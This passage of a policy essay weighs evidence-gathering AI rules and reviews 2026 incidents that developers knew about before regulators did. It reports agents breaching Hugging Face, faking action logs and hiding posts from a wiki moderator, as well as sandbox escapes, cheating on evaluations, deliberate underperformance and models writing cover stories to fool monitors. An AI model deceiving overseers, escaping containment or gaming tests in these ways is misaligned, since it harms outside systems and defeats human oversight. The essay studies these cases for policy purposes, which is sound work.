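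Some dangers also leave little evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The flights were evidence of safety, but people gave them too much weight.

Many proposed laws apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of money or computing power, and both are poor measures of danger. Casper and colleagues agree that this is a serious weakness in a rule that restricts what a company may release. If a rule merely requires the company to register its model, a badly placed threshold makes some firms fill in forms unnecessarily. Casper and colleagues consider that burden "practically negligible" beside the risks. In the two-period example, the mistake would waste 0.5 instead of 20.

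The reasoning is sound where developers have the answer or could get it, but weaker under shared ignorance. If a company cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, the government will learn from its report only that nobody knows. That may still be useful, particularly if several companies' reports together reveal a pattern, but the benefit is smaller than the word "opposite" suggests.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that their 15 policy goals would burden developers too much. They reply that substantive rules generally cost far more, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on the list, such as risk assessments. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to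 each send one email every few months.

Sending the email is cheap, but somebody has to run the tests behind it, and the agency has to protect what it receives. The companies' earlier promises are also weaker evidence than Casper and colleagues suggest, because a company that promised to assess its risks did not promise to do so in a regulator's format and on its schedule, with penalties for errors. The 15 goals also vary in cost. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more burdensome than reports, though they think a well-designed audit still costs companies little. Even so, in the two-period example, the reporting duty would have to cost eight times as much, 4 instead of 0.5, before waiting became as cheap.

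The other objection to process rules is that governments may use the evidence of danger they collect to justify stricter rules, or courts may use it to hold developers liable. Casper and colleagues admit that this happens and that it can hurt companies. They reply that the stricter rules would come from people whom the evidence had persuaded, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

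Mandatory incident reports give unbalanced evidence, because nobody has to report what went right. Officials who read only these reports could easily overestimate the danger. Collecting figures on ordinary use as well would show them whether ten failures came from a thousand uses or a billion. The imbalance is a poor reason to collect nothing, since officials without any reports will rely on whatever incident was in the news.

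### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock reach policies similar to those of Casper and colleagues, but for different reasons. Their main concern is the government's limited ability to predict technology, rather than the reliability of the evidence that industry produces. They also presume, roughly, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

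One argument against waiting rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that some government oversight is inevitable because the technology would have military uses. The fourth is that building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

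The last assumption separates Winter and Bullock from people who simply want to wait. In the two-period example, the government can read a report and pass a good rule at once. A real agency needs staff who understand the report, a secure place to keep it, and the legal power to respond. Winter and Bullock therefore propose reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay for technical staff. They also favor "if-then" rules, which a legislature passes in advance but which take effect only if a specified event occurs. Such rules would let the government act sooner after learning of a danger, and they would cost companies little if the event never happened.

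The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that a measure is worth paying for if there is even a 5% chance that it helps with the most important invention in history. This argument is too broad. It would justify nearly any AI programme, and a government still has to choose which programmes to staff first.

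They distinguish between publishing information and reporting it to an agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's work, but it can expose trade secrets. A confidential report can contain more detail, so they would have companies publish what is harmless and send the rest to the national government. They also oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them, because that would remove a choice without replacing it.

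One objection the essay considers is that capable regulators may regulate too much, and it admits that nobody can rule this out. It relies on elected politicians to oversee regulators, and most of its proposals give officials information and staff but no power to forbid anything. It does not recommend wider emergency powers because of the danger that a government will abuse its control over AI.

It is harder to know when to stop preparing. Winter and Bullock accept that substantive rules may become necessary once very powerful AI is "imminent or underway", but they don't say what evidence would show this. The 17 academics' milestones had the same weakness. A government trying to keep its options open could therefore wait so long that it loses one.

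The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this predicament the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues attribute it partly to gaps in the science and partly to knowledge that only developers have. Requiring developers to report what they know can directly address only the second cause. Evidence would also not be enough by itself, because companies would still lose customers to rivals if they delayed a release for more tests, and legislatures would still be slow.

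Bengio and colleagues add that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, including incident reporting, but that these are too new for anyone to be sure how useful they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, goes further and encourages policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers, on the grounds that this would greatly help research into the risks.

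How much such reporting helps depends on how often developers know something that regulators don't. The two-period example gives a rough threshold. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.2 and the truth would emerge after the first period anyway. A report then saves 4 if the firm knows the answer and nothing otherwise, so the duty covers its cost of 0.5 if the chance that the firm knows is above one in eight. If the truth would otherwise stay hidden, a report from a firm that knows saves 8, and the threshold falls to one in sixteen.

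## What have AI developers known that governments and the public did not?

Events in 2026 give some idea of what developers know that regulators do not, and how that information becomes public. AI companies disclosed some of their bad news themselves. Outsiders learned the rest from the victim of a break-in, researchers searching the web, and anonymous sources who talked to reporters. Most of these cases involve OpenAI, probably in part because its models caused the most serious known incident and many people then looked for others.

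### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July 2026 and said it suspected an AI agent, which is a model set up to carry out long tasks by itself. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible. It had been running a cybersecurity test, and the agents had looked for the answers at Hugging Face, which might have had them. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) gives these dates in a letter to Sam Altman and adds that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI did not identify.

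OpenAI owned up within five days of the announcement. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the company discovered the attack only on 19 July, which would cut the delay to two days. That is quick, but OpenAI had less choice than the speed suggests, because the victim was a technology company that had already gone public and suspected an AI agent. If OpenAI had kept quiet, somebody might have traced the agents anyway.

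The July disclosures were incomplete. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and their findings came out in late August. Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents, which had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote to Altman on 2 September that some agents had faked records of their actions and that none had alerted a human.

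Redwood praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Casar objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators, supervised their access for six days, and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can share records generously while choosing the period they cover.

The choice of period mattered because, according to Casar, agents had first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, a month before the period began. OpenAI's security systems then flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests continued each time. In a separate letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar notes that OpenAI's own report admits an internal team noticed unauthorised communication among the models in late May, but nobody escalated it.

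The company therefore had part of the warning for about six weeks before the attack, which *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates to 9–13 July. Senior staff may not have understood it. In a large company, one team can know something that the people who decide whether to stop a test have never heard of.

### The German wiki

In May and June, other OpenAI agents had been posting on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. The site was 25 years old and largely inactive, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The researchers who found the posts think OpenAI had asked the agents to look things up on the web within a time limit. The agents were supposed to read web pages but not write on them. They used the wiki to swap answers, share ways around OpenAI's restrictions and discuss how to hide what they were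 doing.

The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May (tbreak, 2026). On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and began cleaning up what looked like spam. In Willison's timeline, activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. By 19 June the agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

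Nobody outside OpenAI connected any of this with the company until late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, were then searching the internet for signs of misbehaving agents. On 4 September their group published a report, and Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The evidence against OpenAI was strong but circumstantial. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site.

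Accounts of the incident give different totals. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages, posted over six weeks under 3,700 different names. These figures are compatible, because "more than 15,000" is a minimum and an edit may not be the same as a message. The higher figure is better because it comes from the researchers who counted the messages and published their data for others to check. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about nearly 20,000 messages on public websites, which looks like the same figure rounded up, perhaps including some messages from other sites.

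The agents' assignment matters more than the exact number of posts. The researchers' own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes an ordinary task of retrieving information from the web, and one of the backup pages had a title about construction wages. Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking a test of hacking ability, as in the Hugging Face case. Agents that cheat and conspire while looking up wage statistics are harder to explain away than a model that hacks something during a hacking test. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that rogue behaviour may not be confined to cybersecurity tests.

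### What OpenAI knew about the wiki, and when

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after the Reuters story, and said that such events called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the posts (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026). The evidence on when it learned of them comes from website logs and unnamed people.

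The logs show visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 and 22 June, just before the posting stopped. Mowshowitz concludes that the company knew before the attack on Hugging Face, and Willison also presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. The timing fits, but the logs don't show whom the visitors told afterwards. An engineer could have found the posts and stopped the agents without telling a manager.

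Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public. They said the company kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four unnamed people also said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance from others at OpenAI, including legal advisers. Nolan's later coverage describes the sources as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet, but the Reuters story does not say this.

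OpenAI denied part of it. A spokesperson told Reuters that claims "that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". That denial does not address whether officials had known for weeks. The spokesperson also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach. OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents, the spokesperson said.

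In its public statement, OpenAI described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish its own reporting framework. The comparison with earlier cases is reasonable for the agents' behaviour, because by late August the public knew that OpenAI's agents could set up a message board and cheat together. But the wiki posts began before the Hugging Face attack and apparently came from a harmless assignment. No one could have learned either fact from the earlier disclosures.

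Von Arx, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. If OpenAI found the posts on 21 or 22 June, it had about two and a half weeks to publish, and somebody would then have had to recognise the danger and tighten the next round of tests. That is possible, but OpenAI could have tightened its own tests without public disclosure, and it let them continue after two alerts from its own security systems, so telling its test teams might have achieved more than telling the public.

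### Whether OpenAI refused to answer Congress

Members of Congress had asked OpenAI about other incidents before the wiki story broke. Greg Casar, Pat Ryan of New York and 27 other members signed the letter of 10 August, which contained 23 questions. They asked how often models had reached the open internet from a training or test environment without authorisation. They also asked how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. Another question was about other incidents that had affected outside companies "in similar ways", such as by breaching their internal systems.

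Asked about similar cases, OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Casar's letter of 2 September quotes OpenAI's footnote, which refers to "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar complained that OpenAI declined to describe or count these activities. Ryan's statement after the wiki story that OpenAI had refused to answer is therefore not quite right, and neither are other accounts that say OpenAI mentioned the incident in a footnote.

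The dates match the wiki posts, but the words Casar quotes do not mention a wiki, and agents had also accessed the internet without permission in late May. A reader could not have learned from those words that thousands of messages were on a public website. Still, a company that had decided to deny everything would be unlikely to have given the right months. Mowshowitz calls the reply a cover-up because the question about unauthorised actions clearly covered the wiki. He is right that it did, but OpenAI could argue that the other question, about similar harm to companies, did not cover posts on a public wiki.

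On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) had made an even broader request, asking OpenAI for all materials on any prior incident in which one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a computer, network or online service. Officials at both levels of government had therefore asked the right question at least three weeks before two people using a web browser gave the public an answer.

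European officials may have known earlier. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived in the summer, the Commission had information that Congress was still asking for, but if it arrived that weekend, the Commission learned of the incident from the news, as the public did.

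### The other websites

Once the researchers had published their data, other people could look for the same phrases and odd names elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and was sharing new sites within hours. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 9 September the finds included a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. Agents had also traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

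Because these agents had permission to use the web, the researchers think they were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported at least 14 sites in total, but noted that most held only a handful of posts, much of the activity had not been independently confirmed, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI, which could presumably have checked its own logs, had acknowledged only the German wiki.

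### Tens of thousands of other incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of model behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had got round guardrails, set up message boards, escaped from test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. The cases came from internal tests and real use, and many were not public. The report relies entirely on unnamed sources.

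The total may be less alarming than it sounds. Some of the cases arose in tests where the company was trying to make the model misbehave, to find problems before customers do. The total also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the company.

The figure of twenty thousand incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times the models ran. Mills' sources say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4% of 500,000 runs but only 0.2% of ten million. A safety researcher would want to know which rate is closer to the truth, what share of the runs were deliberate provocations, and whether the rate is rising from one model to the next. Only the companies have the records needed to work this out.

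Some of the incidents became public in the days before the Axios report, when OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website, and tried to break into other sites, including US government sites. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Altman said that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

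According to Mills' sources, some people at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face case as a one-off and expected later disclosures to be less severe. They may be right about severity, but by then outsiders had found, without the company's help, at least one other large case in which agents coordinated and went where they were not allowed.

### Models that stayed inside the company

Developers also know how an unreleased model performs in safety tests. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

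Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within the scope of its task and the other of whether it reported its own actions truthfully. People who argue about AI rules often disagree over whether newer models are becoming safer. OpenAI had evidence that one newer model was less safe in these two respects, and the public learned of it because a newspaper found out first.

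The episode also reflects well on OpenAI, which ran the tests, took a bad result seriously and gave up a product launch. A regulator that wanted responsible developers would want more decisions like this. But cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, and Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe within the company as well as after release.

The most worrying account of unreleased models comes almost entirely from unnamed sources. Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. The sources said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models publicly, and some people wanted to stop training new ones.

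The sources made one testable claim, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide the reasoning they write out before acting, or write a "cover story" for the people checking it. Researchers monitor many models by reading this reasoning, so if the claim is true, a safety method that companies have relied on is failing in the models where it matters most. Only the companies have the transcripts that would show how often this happens.

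More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but it is unclear what proportion of the staff share their views, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. Neither company denied the report's main point in the statements Axios printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

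Companies are much more open about what their unreleased models do well. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) noted that OpenAI had an unreleased model with gold-medal performance on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. In 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Such results show that a stronger model exists and roughly how good it is at mathematics, but they reveal little about whether it follows instructions or deceives the people who test it.

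### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers do publish bad news about their models. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, in 1.5% of test runs. According to Mills' September report, Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping. The figure therefore measures how often the model breaks a rule when obeying it means failure, and is probably far higher than the rate in ordinary work.

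No reporter had to extract this useful information. According to Nolan's article on the wiki, OpenAI similarly published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched at the start of September. The evaluation showed a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. Rivals and critics could use this finding against OpenAI, so the companies are publishing some unflattering results too.

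But the published results mostly describe how a model tends to behave, not particular events. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, argues that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific incidents. The company told the public that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, but not that its agents had spent weeks evading restrictions on a German website. The distinction is a good one, but it has exceptions. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins after searching its logs.

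Anthropic also received a congressional letter on 10 August. The Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complains that the company's reply did not address how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their containers in the past year. Three weeks later, Anthropic published the rate at which Opus 5.5 did so in a test the company had designed. Outsiders can use that rate to compare models if Anthropic keeps the test the same, but they cannot use it to work out how many times a model has escaped during real work.

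Outsiders also find it hard to check what developers publish. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, Holz credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. He objected that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. He wrote that the results of pre-release tests on models remain largely inaccessible.

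Holz overstates the point about discovery, since Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems before OpenAI disclosed anything. A few weeks later, the wiki report showed that outsiders could find a large incident without any access to OpenAI. In both cases, though, the agents had left traces on computers outside the company. The 1,200 agents that coordinated before the Hugging Face attack used OpenAI's infrastructure, and outsiders could count them only because OpenAI gave investigators access. Holz's point about verification is stronger. The wiki researchers had thousands of posts but could not prove who had run the agents until OpenAI acknowledged that it had.

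Access before a release has helped some outsiders find problems. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during its tests. But access is often limited. Testers frequently share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they run out of capacity before they can finish a thorough evaluation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). For one set of large worst-case experiments, OpenAI had assessors review its methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves, saying that few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure. That reason is practical, but it means the assessors worked from the company's results.

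### Kinds of private knowledge

The cases from 2026 show that developers have held several kinds of private knowledge, some of which would be much easier to report than others. A company can send a regulator a test score or an incident log, but it would struggle to record its engineers' misgivings on a form. The cases cannot show how often a developer already knows what a regulator would ask, because nobody outside the companies can count the cases that never became public.

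| What developers knew | Example | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| That an incident had happened | Agents' posts on DseWiki | Researchers searched the web, and Reuters published |
| Early warning signs | Unauthorised communication in late May; security alerts on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's report and outside investigations, after the Hugging Face attack |
| How many incidents there were | Tens of thousands of cases under investigation | Unnamed sources, through Mills |
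| Safety results for an unreleased model | GPT-6.1 Astra's deception | A newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed |
| How often a model misbehaves in tests | Claude Opus 5.5's attempts to escape | Anthropic's system card |
| What an unreleased model can do | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis | An Anthropic mathematician presented it |
| What staff think of the danger | Doubts that the strongest models can be released safely | Unnamed sources, through Mills |

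## What do AI developers not know about their own systems?

Developers lack many answers too, and on those questions the supporters of deferral have a point. Engineers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than adding abilities one by one as they would add features to a word processor. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, note that developers are sometimes unsure even after testing. They quote Sam Altman's remark that until OpenAI trains a model, predicting its abilities is "like a fun guessing game". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, still calls the way models gain abilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

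Giving outsiders access to a developer's internal data doesn't always resolve uncertainty. During 2026 Anthropic gave METR wide access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. That evidence is private knowledge, but METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

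In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's central estimate that AI progress was running about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. At the low end, a year's worth of the earlier progress now takes about nine months, and at the high end it takes four. METR could not narrow the range further, even though it had seen the redacted evidence.

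This uncertainty makes it hard to say when a model has crossed a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Companies presumably use surveys like this because they have no better way to measure the risk.

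### What a test result proves

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from that year. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Before the second test, nobody had a principled way to tell that the first result was so far below what the model could do.

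A test task is also a stand-in for a real one. Suppose a company worried about attacks on banks tests whether its model can find flaws in a small program. A model that fails might still help a criminal get into a bank's systems by writing a convincing email to an employee. Barnett and Thiergart say that a reassuring result depends on three assumptions: the testers thought of every route to harm, nobody could do the real task without being able to do the test task, and the testers drew out the model's full ability. They want developers to state and justify these assumptions.

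The assumptions are easier to justify when the worry is misuse, because testers only have to be better than the likely attackers. They may be better than amateurs, but perhaps not better than a hostile government. If the worry is that a misaligned model will cause harm by itself, the testers would need to find everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. That is right for a single test, but repeated failures by skilled testers surely make the ability less likely, even if nobody can say by how much.

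A model might also underperform on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK government research, says models can sometimes do this when prompted. The researchers had not yet seen a model do it unprompted.

Even a successful test result can be misleading, because models cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried it, taking shortcuts that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, since AISI's monitoring can miss attempts. When AISI asked the models about what they had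 done, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI checks its published results by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. That check takes time, and it doesn't always rescue a measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

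| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle one had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

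### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that such a model may also behave worse, because it treats the consequences as unreal. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model had remarked too often that it was in a test.

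It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. When the written reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed that it suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks, compared with 39% otherwise. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous request looks more like a test and is also easier to refuse. Overall, *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

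METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR says it could become more worried, since the model may have learned to avoid detection. An outsider who sees only the improved score cannot tell whether the model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and METR thinks finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

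### What Anthropic had not looked for

Some of what developers don't know is much easier to find out. On 23 July, Anthropic began looking for tests in which Claude had got onto the internet, and within a day it found three break-ins. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search also missed a break-in. Anthropic had used an AI agent to go through the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting records for METR. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

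In the wider search that followed, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence but not proof, partly because an AI reviewer can be misled. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the worst of the four transcripts, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

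Whether the break-ins had happened was an untested question rather than a case of shared ignorance, since Anthropic already had the records and the tools to search them. Somebody could have checked whether the test machines were really offline, even without imagining that a break-in was possible. Anthropic lists checking the connections and reading the logs more thoroughly among the steps that might have prevented the incidents.

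Anthropic's safety tests had also never included a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no permitted solution. Anthropic built one after the incidents. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the worst incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

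The gap in testing mattered because Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included training meant to teach the model to accept that it could not finish a task. The version without that training did slightly worse on the safety tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now calls the decision a mistake made on imperfect information.

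In July, Anthropic said the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and that the models had read the evidence in ways that suited their task. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence from the incidents meant, and they found no single cause.

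The July report had also cited, as a somewhat reassuring sign, a newer model that stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from the same point, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic says that building tests that are representative of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. The incidents therefore began with a question that had not been tested and led to several cases of shared ignorance.

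### Effects that no laboratory test can measure

A laboratory test might show that a model drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer, but not whether law firms will hire fewer junior lawyers as a result. That depends on the firms' clients, their competitors and how the partners like to work. The developer can count the contracts its model drafts, but its records don't show whether firms cut back on hiring. Employers and government statisticians are better placed to find out, though they can measure the effect only after it happens.

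Effects on users can also build up slowly. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* mentions two of the survey's concerns, uncritical trust in AI answers and the growing use of AI companions. A developer can test whether a single reply is harmful. It may also be able to see that someone talks to a companion for five hours a day, but not whether she would have been just as lonely without it. It could study willing users for six months, but nobody can yet know how twenty years of companion use affects a person.

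When AI agents from many companies interact, they may also produce effects that none of the companies intended. In one of Anthropic's simulated business tests, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A developer can test one model for this behavior, but it cannot easily test what happens to prices when hundreds of shops use agents from several developers, because it sees only its own. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) relays a warning from criminology that interacting agents may produce collective outcomes that predictions about single agents miss. Part of this question could be tested within one company but has not been, and Anthropic says it is now adapting its safety tests to include groups of agents.

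### What governments have seen

Some governments know things about frontier models that the public doesn't. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has tested such models since November 2023, in areas critical to national security and public safety. AISI published its first overview of the results in December 2025. Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous behaviour, so it can see abilities that ordinary users cannot. A legislator who says that nobody outside the companies knows what a model can do may therefore be wrong, although what British officials know does little to help legislators in California.

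Governments' results have the same weaknesses as companies' results, and they go out of date quickly. When the overview came out in December, the UK government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". In late July 2026, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, agents in an AISI test took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and some created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The two results are compatible, because AISI was testing newer models and had deliberately given them internet access. But anyone still relying on the December statement that summer would have been badly misinformed.

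### Which questions are which

The table sorts nine questions that matter for AI rules. Some have two labels, either because the answer has several parts or because a developer could change the question's category by investigating it.

| Question | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model do a particular dangerous task? | Private knowledge | The developer usually tests first, and a success without cheating settles it |
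| Does it have a dangerous ability that no test has revealed? | Shared ignorance | A failed test does not prove that the ability is absent |
| Will it behave in real use as it does in tests? | Shared ignorance | Nobody can yet build tests that reliably predict this |
| Have the developer's models broken into outside systems? | Untested until the developer searches, then private knowledge | Anthropic found three cases within a day of starting to look |
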